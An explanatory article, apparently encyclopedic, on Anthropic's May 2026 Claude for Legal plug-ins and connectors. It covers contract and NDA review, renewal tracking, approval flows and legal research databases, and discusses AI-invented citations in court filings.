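# Claude for Legal: Anthropic's May 2026 expansion into legal work

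## What Anthropic released in May 2026

Claude for Legal is a collection of tools for legal work that the American company Anthropic released on 12 May 2026. The tools run on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to reply in writing to instructions and documents. The release consisted of 12 plug-ins and more than 20 connectors. A plug-in is an installable package that equips Claude for one kind of work, such as employment law or litigation. A connector lets Claude search, read and sometimes change data in another company's software, such as the system where a law firm keeps its case files.

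Existing paying Claude customers could use everything in the release, Quartz reported, and Anthropic's announcement, *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), lists no separate price. The cheapest suitable plan, Claude Pro, cost $20 a month in January 2026, according to Simon Willison's *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026). It still costs $20 in December, or $17 a month for customers who pay yearly, according to the price list in Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*. Most of the legal connectors also require a separate account with the outside service. They are marked "customer subscription" in Anthropic's *claude-for-legal*, the public repository that holds the plug-ins' files. The only legal source marked "public" is CourtListener, a collection of US court records.

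News reports covered only part of the release. Quartz, drawing on Bloomberg, named two of the tools, "commercial counsel" for supplier contracts and another for studying for the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise. It also mentioned the links to outside legal software, including the Westlaw research database. No plug-in in Anthropic's announcement is called "commercial counsel", which is a job title for a lawyer who handles a company's contracts with suppliers and customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) uses the term in that sense, alongside "employment counsel" and "corporate counsel", and lists under it the checking of non-disclosure agreements and software subscriptions. Anthropic's Commercial Legal plug-in does both, so the two names refer to one tool.

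The bar exam tool is part of a broader plug-in called Law Student. Research databases are a minority of the connectors. The announcement names 22 organisations, of which only three (Legal Data Hunter, Midpage and Trellis) are listed under legal research. Thomson Reuters, Descrybe and the Free Law Project, listed elsewhere, also supply case law. Most of the others store contracts and case files, host documents for company sales, or sort evidence for lawsuits.

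The full set of plug-ins covers nine areas of practice, two educational settings and one tool for finding more tools.

| Plug-in | What it does |
|---|---|
| Commercial Legal | Checks supplier contracts, non-disclosure agreements and software subscriptions against a company's negotiating positions; tracks renewals |
| Corporate Legal | Reviews a target company's documents in a merger, drafts board consents, runs the closing checklist |
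| Employment Legal | Reviews hires and dismissals, tests whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, tracks leave deadlines |
| Privacy Legal | Reviews data-processing agreements, drafts privacy assessments and replies to people who ask for their data |
| Product Legal | Reviews product launches and checks whether marketing claims have support |
| Regulatory Legal | Follows new rules and compares them with a company's policies |
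| AI Governance Legal | Sorts proposed uses of AI by a company's own rules, reviews AI suppliers' terms |
| IP Legal | Makes first checks on trademarks and patents, drafts takedown notices, checks open-source licences |
| Litigation Legal | Builds chronologies, prepares witness examinations, drafts sections of court briefs |
| Law Student | Drills students with questions, grades practice essays, prepares them for the bar exam |
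| Legal Clinic | Handles client intake, deadlines and case memos in law school clinics, with a review queue for the supervisor |
| Legal Builder Hub | Finds and installs skills by outside authors after security and licence checks |

### How the parts fit together

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to finish a task, rather than only answering a question. For example, it might open a folder, read forty contracts and save a table of their end dates as a spreadsheet. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's application for this kind of office work. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), describes how the user gives Claude access to a folder and sets a task, and Claude makes a plan and works through it. A single task can take minutes or hours, according to the company's deployment guide, *Claude for the legal industry*, and the lawyer reviews the result at the end.

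A skill is a written set of instructions, usually a plain text file, that gives Claude a fixed method for one task instead of leaving it to choose its own. A skill for reviewing contracts, for example, specifies which clauses to look at, in what order, what to do when one is missing, and how to lay out the answer. A plug-in bundles the skills for one area of practice with the connectors they need. It can also include subagents, which are helper agents that do one limited job, such as checking a citation, and report back. Subagents are useful partly because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Each has its own working space, so a long case doesn't fill up the main agent's.

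The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Claude sends a request to the other company's system and works from what it returns, so a lawyer doesn't have to download a document and upload a copy to Claude. The connectors for document systems sign in as the individual user, so Claude can reach only files that user can already open.

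Company legal departments commonly review non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), short contracts in which each side promises to keep the other's information secret. Suppose a salesperson receives one and wants to know whether to sign it. The company's lawyers have already installed Commercial Legal and answered its setup interview. Claude used their answers to write a practice profile, a text file that contains the company's playbook (its written negotiating positions) and the names of those who can approve exceptions. In this example, the playbook allows a duty of secrecy of up to three years.

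A lawyer with an NDA to review types the plug-in's review command in Cowork, and Claude fetches the agreement through the Google Drive connector. The command covers three skills, for supplier agreements, NDAs and software subscriptions, and Claude follows the one for NDAs. It reads the practice profile, compares the agreement with the playbook and grades it green, yellow or red. If the agreement requires five years of secrecy, Claude can propose three as a redline, which appears in Word as a tracked change for the lawyer to accept or reject. Another skill finds the right person to approve an exception and drafts the request. In its guide, Anthropic recommends NDAs as a first trial and promises "a clean redline in ninety seconds", which is a sales illustration and not a measured result.

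Anthropic's repository is unclear about how much a lawyer still has to read. Anthropic warns there that every output is a draft for a lawyer to review, but it describes the NDA tool's aim as sorting the agreements "so only the hard ones hit a lawyer's desk". A department that takes the warning literally will save reading time on the easy agreements but still have a lawyer look at each one.

The repository also uses the word "agent" loosely. It lists dozens of agents with job-like names, but two of them, NDA Triager and Vendor Agreement Reviewer, are the same command applied to different contracts. Others are closer to agents in the ordinary sense. Renewal Watcher, for example, automatically checks a company's contracts every week and reports the cancellation deadlines.

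### Text files, and where they run

Anthropic writes of the repository that "everything is markdown and JSON." Markdown is plain text with a few marks for headings and lists, and JSON is a text format for settings. A lawyer who can edit a document can open a skill, read what it tells Claude to do and change it. Anthropic published the plug-ins, which are mostly written legal procedure, as open source, so a firm may also copy them and build its own version. Claude itself remains a paid service, and the files need a model to carry out their instructions.

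Besides Cowork, lawyers can use the same files in Microsoft Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, where Claude appears in a panel beside the document. Claude keeps its context between programs, so after marking up a contract in Word, it can write the covering email in Outlook without being briefed again. In Outlook, it can also identify incoming requests for contract work and draft replies.

Firms with their own software staff can also build Claude into their existing systems through Anthropic's programming interface, either directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. For a few of the plug-ins, Anthropic also supplied "cookbooks", ready-made files for running an agent unattended as a hosted service. Anthropic's announcement lists these as Commercial, Corporate, Litigation, Product and Litigation again. The repository also has five cookbooks, but the fifth monitors for new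 regulations, so the second "Litigation" is probably a mistake for "Regulatory Legal".

Cowork began as a program on the user's own computer. Since May, it has also become available on the web and on phones, and Anthropic is merging it with the ordinary Claude chat. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, an organisation's sessions can run on the user's machine or on Anthropic's servers. On the Enterprise plan, the server option is off until an administrator turns it on.

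### From Cowork to the May release

Anthropic released the legal tools less than three weeks after Cowork. It launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview", an early version for users to try, available only on Apple computers and to subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month. It extended access to the $20 plan on 16 January, to the plans for organisations a week later, and to Windows users on 10 February.

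Anthropic launched its first legal plug-in on 30 January. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) covered the launch that day, and Goodman gives the same date in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. LawSites, a news site on legal technology, puts the launch in early February, and ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* also says February. The later date probably comes from the reaction to the launch. The legal press took up the story the following week, with Legal Tech News publishing *Claude's New Legal Plugin Could Threaten Dominance of Legal Tech's AI Leaders* (2026) on 3 February, and shares in legal publishers and software companies fell sharply.

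The small product behind that fall was one of 11 plug-ins that Anthropic published together, including others for sales, finance, marketing and biology research. Anthropic's *Personalizzare Cowork con i plugin* describes it in a single line: "Review documents, flag risks, and track compliance". The main difference between the two releases is that the first had one general plug-in for every kind of lawyer, while the May release divided the work by area of practice. LawSites called the first plug-in "relatively modest" in retrospect and the May release "the main event".

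Anthropic presented new features for large organisations at an online event on 24 February, the date given on the page for its *The Briefing* (2026). VentureBeat listed the accompanying connectors, which included links to the electronic-signature company Docusign, the online legal service LegalZoom and Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to law firms. Organisations could also set up private plug-in collections and decide which employees could use what. Docusign explained that its connector let a user start a new customer's paperwork from inside Cowork and receive a notice once the customer's identity check was complete. Docusign and Harvey are also among the "new" connectors of May, so the figure of more than 20 includes at least two partners whose software Claude could already connect to.

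On 10 April Anthropic released a test version of Claude in Microsoft Word to customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. The Next Web's *Anthropic brings Claude into Microsoft Word* (2026) noted that contract review came first among the company's examples and that every edit appeared as a tracked change. Lawyers already negotiate by exchanging marked-up drafts, so they could use Claude's edits without changing how they worked. By May, Anthropic was describing legal professionals as the most engaged Cowork users of any group of office workers.

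*Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (Anthropic, 28 October 2026) reports that Anthropic has added more than 60 legal connectors since May, including Bloomberg Law and Harvey's competitor Legora. It also introduces ready-made trackers and dashboards that a legal team can fill with its own data and share with colleagues. One compares the quotations and page references in a legal document with their sources, and another lists every clause that departs from a company's standard terms. Legal teams had asked most often for simpler setup and easier collaboration, which suggests that the May plug-ins, with their commands and a 10-to-20-minute interview for each, were harder to set up than the launch material implied.

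The underlying model has also changed. Anthropic built the May release on Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, which it then called its most capable public model for legal reasoning and long documents. Stronger models have since replaced it, most recently Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because the plug-ins are written instructions, a newer model can follow them without a rewrite. The same NDA skill may therefore give better results in December than it did in May.

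## Reviewing supplier contracts: the "commercial counsel" plug-in

Anthropic's description of the Commercial Legal plug-in is titled *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, which explains the name in the news reports. The plug-in is for the lawyers, contract managers, buyers and sales staff who handle a company's everyday contracts. It reviews contracts and can trace how amendments have changed a contract. The reviews all rely on the practice profile, so a new user starts with the interview that produces it.

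### The setup interview

In the interview, Claude asks what the company wants in its contracts, who can approve exceptions, and what the lawyer dreads receiving. It also asks whether the playbook is for selling, buying or both, because buyers and sellers take opposite positions on nearly everything. For example, a software buyer wants its supplier to pay for large losses, while a seller wants to limit what it might owe. A user who chooses both gets only the selling playbook at first and has to run the interview again for purchases. Until then, Claude should stop when it receives a supplier's contract and ask for the buying playbook.

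Claude then asks for five to ten recently signed agreements, and Anthropic adds that 20 would give a clearer pattern. Anthropic's *cold-start-interview* tells Claude to work out which positions the company actually accepted and note where they differ from the lawyer's answers. Suppose a lawyer says the company insists on liability caps of at least twelve months' fees, but four of the ten contracts have caps of six. Claude should record the difference, and the lawyer can decide whether six months is an acceptable fallback or a past mistake. But the sample excludes deals the company walked away from, so it is better evidence of what the company has accepted than of what it would refuse.

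Claude writes the profile in plain English and, where possible, in the lawyer's own words. The lawyer can edit the file at any time. If a later review turns up a term that the playbook doesn't cover, Claude asks for the company's position and offers to add it.

A thin profile leads to generic results, and Anthropic calls skipping the setup the "single most common reason" for them. Its instructions conflict on what Claude should do when there is no profile. The *review* skill, which is behind the plug-in's review command, requires Claude to stop and send the user to the interview. *Vendor Agreement Review*, the skill for supplier contracts, lets the user type "provisional" and continue with default assumptions of US law, a medium appetite for risk and no playbook. Claude then looks for terms that are risky for most customers, such as unlimited liability or automatic renewal without notice,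 and labels each finding as provisional. A commercial lawyer would already know to look for these terms, and Claude can't tell from them whether this particular company would accept a six-month cap.

### Reading the contract

Claude first reads the titles of a contract's main agreement and attachments to decide which skills to use. Titles are a better guide than keywords, since a 40-page services contract can use the word "confidential" throughout without being an NDA. By default, Claude lists what it has found and waits for the user to confirm. If several skills apply, it combines their results in one memo.

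Claude next checks which side the company is on. This is usually obvious, but in a resale agreement or partnership it may have to ask. It then reads quickly through the whole contract once to find the type of agreement, the value, the length and the renewal terms. It also considers whether the supplier is a large company that won't negotiate or a start-up that will.

Some important terms may be in another document. The price is often in a separate order form, and Claude needs the price because the contract's value affects who has to approve it. Claude is instructed not to guess a missing price. Instead, the user can supply the figure, say whether it is above or below the approval limit, or send the contract to the more senior approver anyway. The rules on personal data may be in an agreement that the contract mentions only by web address. Claude should report such an agreement as unread rather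 than missing, and offer to fetch it.

Claude next checks for the deal-breaker, the one term the company has told it to look for first. Anthropic's example is a supplier's right to train AI on the customer's data. If Claude finds the deal-breaker, it puts a warning at the top of the memo and suggests either pushing back or walking away. The skill's instructions conflict on what happens next. According to one passage, Claude should end the detailed review there, but the warning template introduces a detailed review "for completeness". A lawyer could therefore get a short warning from one run and a full memo from the next.

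In the main part of the review, Claude compares the contract with each category in the playbook. For every difference, it quotes both texts, explains in a sentence or two what could go wrong for the business, proposes new wording and gives the fallback if the supplier refuses. It also assigns each difference one of four severity levels.

| Level | When it applies | What the lawyer should do |
|---|---|---|
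| Critical | The term is a deal-breaker or on the company's "never accept" list | Refuse to sign until the supplier changes it |
| High | The term is outside the company's fallback range | Push hard, and ask a senior colleague if the supplier won't move |
| Medium | The term is within the fallback range but short of the standard position | Ask for a change in the first round, and accept if it is the last open point |
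| Low | The playbook tolerates the term, or the difference is one of style | Note it and move on |

These levels measure how far a clause departs from the company's playbook, so the same clause can be critical for one company and low for another. Any mistake in the playbook carries over into the ratings. Claude rates business friction separately, because a legally harmless clause can still cause trouble. For example, a customer may be unable to leave a supplier because it can't get its data out in a usable format.

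Companies that already have a written playbook can now do a simpler comparison without the interview. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* describes a ready-made tool for this. The user attaches the playbook and the contracts, and Claude marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing. It sends anything that needs approval to the right person.

Anthropic's *SaaS / Subscription Agreement Review* sets out extra checks for software subscriptions (SaaS, or software as a service, is software rented over the internet). They cover automatic renewal, price rises, retrieving data, reliability, subcontractors, changes to the product and the supplier's use of data for AI. Claude works through seven questions about the use of data for AI. A contract that never mentions AI training may still include a privacy policy that the supplier can change at any time, and a future version could permit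 training. Claude should also check whether the supplier passes customer data to an outside AI company, and Anthropic names itself as one example.

Anthropic doesn't expect customers to win all these points. It writes that large software suppliers negotiate "about as willingly as airlines negotiate ticket terms". A $5,000 tool with easy alternatives deserves a lighter review than a $500,000 system that the customer will build its own products on.

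Claude must also check whether the contract's governing law allows what the playbook asks for. A ban on working for competitors, for instance, is unenforceable in California. Anthropic attaches a reminder to verify each of these legal points, which is warranted because its list miscites California's law on automatic renewals as "CA GBL". GBL stands for New York's General Business Law, and the California rule is in that state's Business and Professions Code.

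### Four questions about a liability cap

A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other when something goes wrong. *Vendor Agreement Review* calls the amount "the least important part of the cap," though a hurried reviewer may look only at that. Claude has to answer four questions about each cap.

- Does it cover all damages or only direct ones? Direct damages are the immediate loss, such as the cost of replacing software that has failed. Indirect damages are the knock-on losses, which often include lost sales.
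- What is the cap measured by? A "12-month cap" might mean the fees that the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim, the fees payable in the current 12 months, or the fees under the current order form. These amounts can differ tenfold, so Claude must quote the exact words.
- What are the exceptions? Contracts often leave data breaches, breaches of confidentiality and intellectual property claims outside the cap. Those are the claims that usually arise in software disputes, so a cap with all three exceptions may limit very little.
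- What is the company's position on each of these points? If the playbook has only a single figure, Claude suggests dividing it up.

For example, suppose a software subscription costs $10,000 a month for one year, paid at the end of each month. The contract caps the supplier's liability at the fees paid in the three months before a claim. The customer's playbook sets a standard cap of twelve months' fees payable, with a fallback of six months. If the customer makes a claim after six months, the contract's cap is $30,000, compared with $120,000 under the playbook's standard position and $60,000 under its fallback. Because the contract's cap is below the fallback, Claude should rate the clause as high.

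The obvious redline changes "three" to "twelve". Six months into the contract, this raises the cap only to $60,000, because the customer has paid just six months' fees.

| How the contract measures the cap | Claim after 2 months | Claim after 6 months | Claim after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees paid in the previous three months (the supplier's text) | $20,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Fees paid in the previous twelve months (only the number changed) | $20,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
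| Six months' fees payable (fallback) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Twelve months' fees payable (standard position) | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The one-word edit gains the customer nothing after two months, when a new system may well be causing trouble. Changing "paid" to "paid and payable", which Anthropic uses as a model edit elsewhere in the skill, may not be enough either. If the clause still refers to the twelve months *before* the claim, only six months' fees have fallen due halfway through the contract. The redline also has to change the period, for example to "fees payable for the current twelve-month term".

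The other questions can matter more than any of these figures. Suppose the software fails, and the customer spends $15,000 on a replacement and loses $200,000 in sales. If the contract excludes indirect damages and the lost sales count as indirect, the customer recovers $15,000 whether the cap is $30,000 or $120,000. If the supplier instead leaks customer records, at a cost of $400,000, and data breaches are an exception to the cap, the customer can claim the full amount under any of the four versions.

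### Redlines, approval and the memo

Anthropic instructs Claude to make the smallest edit that achieves the playbook's position. Where possible, Claude should replace a word rather than a phrase, a phrase rather than a sentence, and a sentence rather than a whole clause. The other side can read small edits quickly and see what the company wants. A complete rewrite forces them to study the clause again and discards wording that was fine. If a rewrite is unavoidable, Claude should add a note explaining it.

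In the liability example, the smallest edit is changing "three" to "twelve", which doesn't achieve the playbook's position. The rule therefore still gives the right result if Claude applies all of it, but Claude will notice the problem only if it first works out what the cap is measured by.

If the reviewer lacks the authority to approve a term or price, Claude uses *escalation-flagger*, Anthropic's skill for finding the right approver. The skill includes a sample table of authority. A paralegal can approve standard terms in contracts below $50,000. A company lawyer can approve terms within the fallback range in contracts up to $500,000, and everything else goes to the general counsel, the head of the legal department. Some terms, such as unlimited liability, go to a named person whatever the price. The subscription above is worth $120,000 a year, so under this table a company lawyer could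 accept a six-month cap but would need the general counsel's approval for a three-month cap.

Claude drafts the approval request so that the approver can decide without opening the contract. It quotes the clause and the playbook, sets out the choices (accept, push back or walk away), recommends one and gives the deadline. The lawyer sends the request. When Claude is unsure whether a term needs approval, it should draft a request anyway. Anthropic reasons that an unnecessary request takes the approver about 30 seconds, while a missed one can commit the company to a term nobody approved. That estimate looks low for a busy general counsel who receives many requests. Anthropic accepts that approvers might start to skim the requests, but leaves it to the lawyers to adjust the limits in the playbook.

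The finished memo opens with two sentences on whether the company can sign and what has to change first. It gives the number of issues at each severity level, lists them from critical to low, and names the approver. It also lists missing standard clauses and any terms better than the company would have asked for, which the lawyer can trade away later. When Claude cites a law or a case, it adds a tag showing where the citation came from. On request, Claude can also produce a two-line version for a chat channel, a short summary for the business, or a Word file with the redlines.

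In its deployment guide, Anthropic reports that its own legal team uses similar skills for NDAs and supplier contracts, and has cut redlining "from hours to minutes per agreement". The guide doesn't give the number of agreements or an error rate, so the claim is little evidence of quality. More usefully, it advises other legal teams to measure how long a review takes before and after they adopt Claude, and how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft without rewriting much of it. The second measure matters because a fast draft may save no time if a lawyer has to rewrite it.

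### Renewals and the weekly checks

Many subscriptions renew automatically unless the customer cancels weeks or months in advance. When Claude finds an automatic renewal clause while reviewing a contract, it can add the contract to a register, a text file that lists each contract's end date, notice period, yearly cost and responsible employee. Anthropic's *renewal-tracker* sorts the coming deadlines by colour: yellow for 45 to 89 days ahead, orange for 14 to 44, and red for 13 or fewer.

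If the subscription in the example ends on 30 June 2027 and requires 90 days' notice, the last day to cancel is Thursday, 1 April 2027. The tracker lists it as yellow from 2 January, orange from 16 February and red from 19 March. The plug-in's Renewal Watcher posts the list on Mondays to the team's chosen channel. The team would therefore first see the contract listed as yellow on 4 January, as orange on 22 February and as red on 22 March, ten days before the cancellation deadline.

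The tracker also allows for weekends and holidays. If the subscription renews for another year, the next deadline falls on Saturday, 1 April 2028, and Claude should move it to Friday, 31 March. It never moves a date later, because notice given on the following Monday would miss the deadline.

If the contract requires notice by certified mail, as some do, the tracker allows five days for delivery, so the customer would have to post its letter by 27 March 2027. The instructions conflict again over which date Claude should base its warnings on. One passage uses the date for sending the notice, and others use the date by which it must arrive. If Claude uses the arrival date, its report of Monday, 29 March will show three days left even though the safe date for posting has already passed.

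The skill also gives two conflicting rules for calculating the deadline after a renewal. One passage correctly counts back from the end of the current term and warns against using the original end date. A later formula uses the original end date, so it would give 1 April 2027 again in the second year. Claude labels each calculated date as needing verification against the contract, and a lawyer should check them. A short, ordinary program would apply the same rule every time.

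A more serious limit is that the tracker covers only contracts in the register. Contracts are added when someone reviews them with the plug-in or imports them in bulk from the company's contract-management software. For older contracts, Claude can search Docusign for agreements from the previous 24 months whose labels mention a subscription or renewal. This would still miss a three-year subscription signed 30 months ago and never filed, so a report with no deadlines doesn't mean the company has none.

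Two other scheduled agents keep the playbook up to date. Every Monday, Deal Debrief looks for newly signed agreements that depart from the playbook and asks the lawyer to record why. Playbook Monitor then looks for positions that the company has overridden at least five times in twelve months and proposes changing them. If the company keeps accepting six-month caps, for example, Claude might suggest making six months the standard position. The lawyer reviews each proposal. This review is important because five concessions may just as easily point to weak negotiation as to an unrealistic playbook.

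### Sorting non-disclosure agreements

Most NDAs are routine, and Anthropic's *NDA Review* aims to sort each one in under a minute. Green means the agreement meets every position in the playbook and can be sent for signature. Yellow means a lawyer should check particular points that depart from the playbook or aren't covered by it. Red means the agreement contains something the company never accepts or has the wrong basic structure, such as one-way secrecy when the company requires it to be mutual. The NDA with five years of secrecy, against a playbook limit of three, would be yellow unless the company had put longer periods on its "never accept" list.

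The colours come from Anthropic's January 2026 plug-in, in which *triage-nda* had Claude compare NDAs with standard screening criteria. The May version has no built-in positions, because Anthropic considers the law, the market and companies' tolerance for risk too varied for safe defaults. Claude may give a green rating only if a lawyer has reviewed the company's positions on NDAs, because otherwise one salesperson could set the rules that the next one relies on.

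Claude also checks whether the document is more than an NDA. Some NDAs include a promise not to hire the other side's staff, an exclusive business arrangement or a transfer of intellectual property. Any such term rules out green, even if the secrecy clauses are perfect. Claude may suggest simple edits, such as deleting a clause or replacing "five" with "three", but it must send the legal department anything that needs new wording. These limits make sense because Anthropic built the tool for sales staff to use on their own.

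Like the rest of the repository, the skill is unclear about whether a lawyer has to see the easy NDAs. Anthropic describes green as the only route to signature without a lawyer's review. Yet before any NDA goes for signature, Claude must ask a user who isn't a lawyer whether they have reviewed it with one, and may not continue without a yes. The instructions don't require proof, so a salesperson can answer "yes" without having consulted a lawyer.

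### What enforces the stops

Claude has to ask the same question before a user who isn't a lawyer sends redlines to a supplier, has a contract signed, or accepts or declines a renewal. If the answer is no, Claude writes a one-page summary for the user to take to a lawyer. Claude doesn't ask lawyers the question, but it still needs an explicit instruction from them before it sends anything for signature.

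These stops are sentences in a text file, and they work only if the model follows them. Developers can also enforce a rule with a hook, a small program that runs automatically before Claude uses a tool and can block the action. Anthropic's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for people who work on the repository, notes that most of the plug-ins contain only an empty hook file and that two have no hook file. So in most of the plug-ins, no separate program will intervene if Claude overlooks a stop in a long session.

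The provisional mode assumes by default that the user is a lawyer, but the stops before sending and signing apply only to people who aren't. If Claude follows the text literally, a salesperson who skips the interview and types "provisional" will never see those stops.

Anthropic sets firmer limits in its files for running agents as a hosted service. In that setup, the main agent can only read local files and delegate work, and only certain helper agents can write files or connect to outside systems. An agent without access to the signature service can't send a contract, even if it misreads its instructions. A company that uses the plug-in in Cowork can get some of the same protection by leaving Docusign disconnected, so that a person has to upload each contract for signature.

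## Connecting Claude to legal research databases

When Claude reviews a contract, it works from a document the lawyer supplied. Legal research starts with a question whose answer is somewhere among millions of court decisions, and Claude can either search a collection of them or rely on what it learned in training. A language model writes by predicting likely next words, and legal citations follow a strict pattern of names, volume, page, court and year. A model can therefore write a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed. Lawyers usually call these hallucinations.

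The problem became widely known in 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in that case, *Mata v. Avianca*. Courts still quote the line to lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

### Invented citations in court

Claude produced a false citation in a lawsuit against Anthropic. Concord and other music publishers had sued the company over song lyrics, and in spring 2025 the two sides were arguing over how many records of Claude conversations Anthropic had to hand over. The number depended on the margin of error of a statistical sample. Anthropic proposed 25% and the publishers 5%. With the other values the parties had agreed on, the usual formula gives about 1 million records at 25% and about 26 million at 5%.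 Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, defended the 25% in a sworn declaration, and one of her footnotes cited an article in the journal *The American Statistician*.

The article was real, and a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm, had found it through Google. Another Latham lawyer, Ivana Dukanovic, explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that she gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The article, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, is about confidence intervals for rare events. The footnote, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025), credited Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel with "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", an article that does not exist. Claude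 also introduced wording errors into two other citations.

Dukanovic gave no reason for the error, but Claude may never have opened the linked page. The web address contains the journal's serial number and the year, which Claude got right, but not the title or authors, which it got wrong. Latham's checkers opened the page, confirmed that the article supported Chen's point, and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they missed the false title and authors.

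Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) asked the court to exclude Chen's whole declaration. The publishers also pointed out that the real article recommends a range of 10% to 50%, which is weak support for 25% as a settled standard. In her 23 May order in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She thought it less grave than it had first appeared, because a person had found a real article. She struck one paragraph of the declaration and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the rest. She then set the margin at about 11.3%, which meant 5 million records.

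A year later, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, had to apologise for more serious errors in an emergency motion it filed in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. The case involved Prince Global Holdings, a company linked to an alleged fraud network in Cambodia. Legal Cheek reported that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that didn't exist.

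Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologised to Chief Judge Martin Glenn in a letter dated 18 April. He acknowledged that the motion contained AI hallucinations as well as errors that seemed partly or wholly manual. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related papers, including wrong volume numbers and quotations that don't appear in the cited cases. The firm rechecked its other filings in the matter and found no more errors it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

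Sullivan & Cromwell already had the usual safeguards. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules and instructed them in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion hadn't followed the AI policy, and that the firm's separate review of citations had also missed the errors. Above the Law argued that lawyers check less strictly when they receive a nearly finished draft. It's unclear from Dietderich's letter whether that happened here, but a human check failed at both Latham and Sullivan & Cromwell, and Anthropic's plug-ins depend on the same kind of check.

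Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, whether the court imposed a penalty or only gave a warning. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The count can't show how often the problem occurs, because the database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and the number of AI-assisted filings without errors. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

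Most of the people in the database represented themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US decisions in October, of which 587 involved lawyers. Only 117 of those 587 name the AI tool. About 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 name Claude, and 30 to 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers. These numbers can't be used to rank the tools by reliability, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each one.

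The quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. The latest figure will probably rise, though. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article, more than it then listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

### One research request, step by step

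With a research connector, Claude can look up a case instead of recalling it. Suppose a defence lawyer in Kentucky is appealing a client's sentence, which the trial judge increased because the client had a leading role in a drug operation. The lawyer wants earlier decisions in which the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, reversed such an increase.

The lawyer uses CourtListener, which the nonprofit Free Law Project runs. Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants* describes how to set up the connector. The lawyer finds it in Claude's directory, signs in to CourtListener and grants Claude access to the account. Sign-in uses OAuth, which gives Claude a revocable permission rather than the lawyer's password. The request then goes through five steps.

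1. **Claude receives a list of tools.** Anthropic's *CourtListener*, the connector's directory page, lists 14 of them. The "search" tool finds documents, "extract_citations" picks out the citations in a text, and "analyze_citations" checks them. Others set up alerts about new filings.
2. **Claude chooses a tool.** Here it would normally choose "search". For less common requests, it can use one general tool to find out which filters CourtListener offers and another to send a query with them. O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is Now Available Inside Claude*, explains that a separate tool for every function would have used up too much of the text a model can work with at once.
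3. **Claude writes the query.** CourtListener accepts both keywords and ordinary sentences. Claude might limit the search to the Sixth Circuit and look for "leadership enhancement" and "vacated". A keyword search in those words could miss a decision that uses the term "role enhancement", so a good search often takes several attempts.
4. **CourtListener checks the account and replies.** Its server confirms that the lawyer has access, runs the search and sends back the matching records. Claude can request more results or retrieve a particular decision.
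5. **Claude writes the answer.** It reads what came back, decides whether to search again, and drafts a reply with a tag on each citation to show its source.

CourtListener supplies the records in step 4, but Claude makes the choices in the other steps. It can search for the wrong words, read too little of a court's decision or describe it badly. It can also skip the database. For LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026), Bob Ambrogi tried the connector before its launch. His question about a copyright case between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence left Claude free to use news and commentary, and it combined material from CourtListener with other sources from the web. He also asked for the five latest entries in the court's record of the case. This request could only be answered from court records, and Claude took the entries from CourtListener.

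The Thomson Reuters connector works differently at step 4. Claude passes the question to CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI system for lawyers, which does the research in Westlaw and returns a report with citations. Claude then writes its answer from that report. Either system can make a mistake in interpreting the case law, so the lawyer needs to read the cited decisions as well as the report.

### What the source tags mean

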